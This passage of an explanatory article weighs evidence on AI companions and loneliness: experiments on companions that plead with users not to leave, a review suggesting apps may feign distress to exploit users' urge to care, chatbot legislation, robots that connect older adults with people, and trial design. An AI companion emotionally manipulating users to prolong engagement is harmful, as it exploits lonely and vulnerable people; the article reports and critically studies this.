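Still, eighty-two more seconds every day would add up to only about eight hours a year, too little to displace many evenings with friends. The participants also weren't really trying to leave, since the researchers told them when to say goodbye. Nobody has tested what happens when a lonely person hears such pleas every night for months.

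In a 2026 review, De Freitas suggests that AI companions could do more damage by seeming distressed. This may draw on people's urge to look after others, so that care they might have given to a friend goes to the app. Older people who have lost a partner or a pet may be especially susceptible, because they have fewer others to care for. The experiments don't support this yet, as guilt did not explain why people stayed, but participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes, which makes this a poor test. If Ruo-Ning Li is right that people need to give care as well as receive it, a needy companion might also satisfy them more than a purely supportive one, and be harder to leave for that reason.

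American lawmakers have mostly addressed a different problem. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) reports that most state bills on chatbots require regular reminders that the user is talking to software. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that nearly all users already know this, and that knowing it does not stop them from responding emotionally.

### Products that lead back to people

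Some products are designed to increase contact with people. ElliQ, a companion robot for older adults, reminds its users to get in touch with others. Its maker told Axios that users interact with it about 50 times a day, but that figure doesn't measure how often they call relatives. Noora, a chatbot from Stanford, lets autistic adults practise empathetic replies, and Axios reports that the skills carried over to real conversations.

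*Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial of 73 lonely people over 65 who lived alone in or near Tokyo. One group received a small robot that reminded them of daily tasks and connected them with human operators or their families, and the other group did not. This trial can test whether the whole service helps, but it can't show that artificial company alone does, because the robot also put participants in touch with people.

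The simplest alternative to an AI companion is another person to text, so the choice is not always between AI and no company at all. The students who texted a stranger in Li and Dunn's trial were also the most likely to continue after it ended, according to UBC, and a service could pair isolated people in the same way. However, a housebound 80-year-old may find texting difficult, and the students had the advantage of living near their partners.

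### Can anyone advise the most isolated people?

The evidence does not justify telling isolated people to avoid AI companions, or prescribing them as a treatment. There is good evidence that companions relieve loneliness in the short term, at least in people who are only mildly lonely. The evidence of lasting benefit comes from before-and-after comparisons and a few small trials, while the evidence of lasting harm comes mainly from surveys of users who were often lonely to begin with. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.2 SD, a trial would need about 390 people in each group, four times as many as the three pooled trials had. It should recruit people with hardly any contacts, compare a companion with both usual life and a regular phone call from a volunteer, and count visits and calls for at least six months.

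Until then, a person who would otherwise spend the evening alone has little reason to give up a chatbot that helps. Warning signs would be distress when the app is down, trouble ending a conversation, or turning down an invitation to chat with the bot instead. A council or care provider faces a different choice, because the money for companion robots could also pay for visitors. The scoping review describes interviews in London and Osaka in which older people and patients with mild memory problems saw some promise in a robot that used a language model, but worried that it would replace human contact. If a council cut visits to pay for robots, people could lose that contact without ever having chosen a robot over a person.
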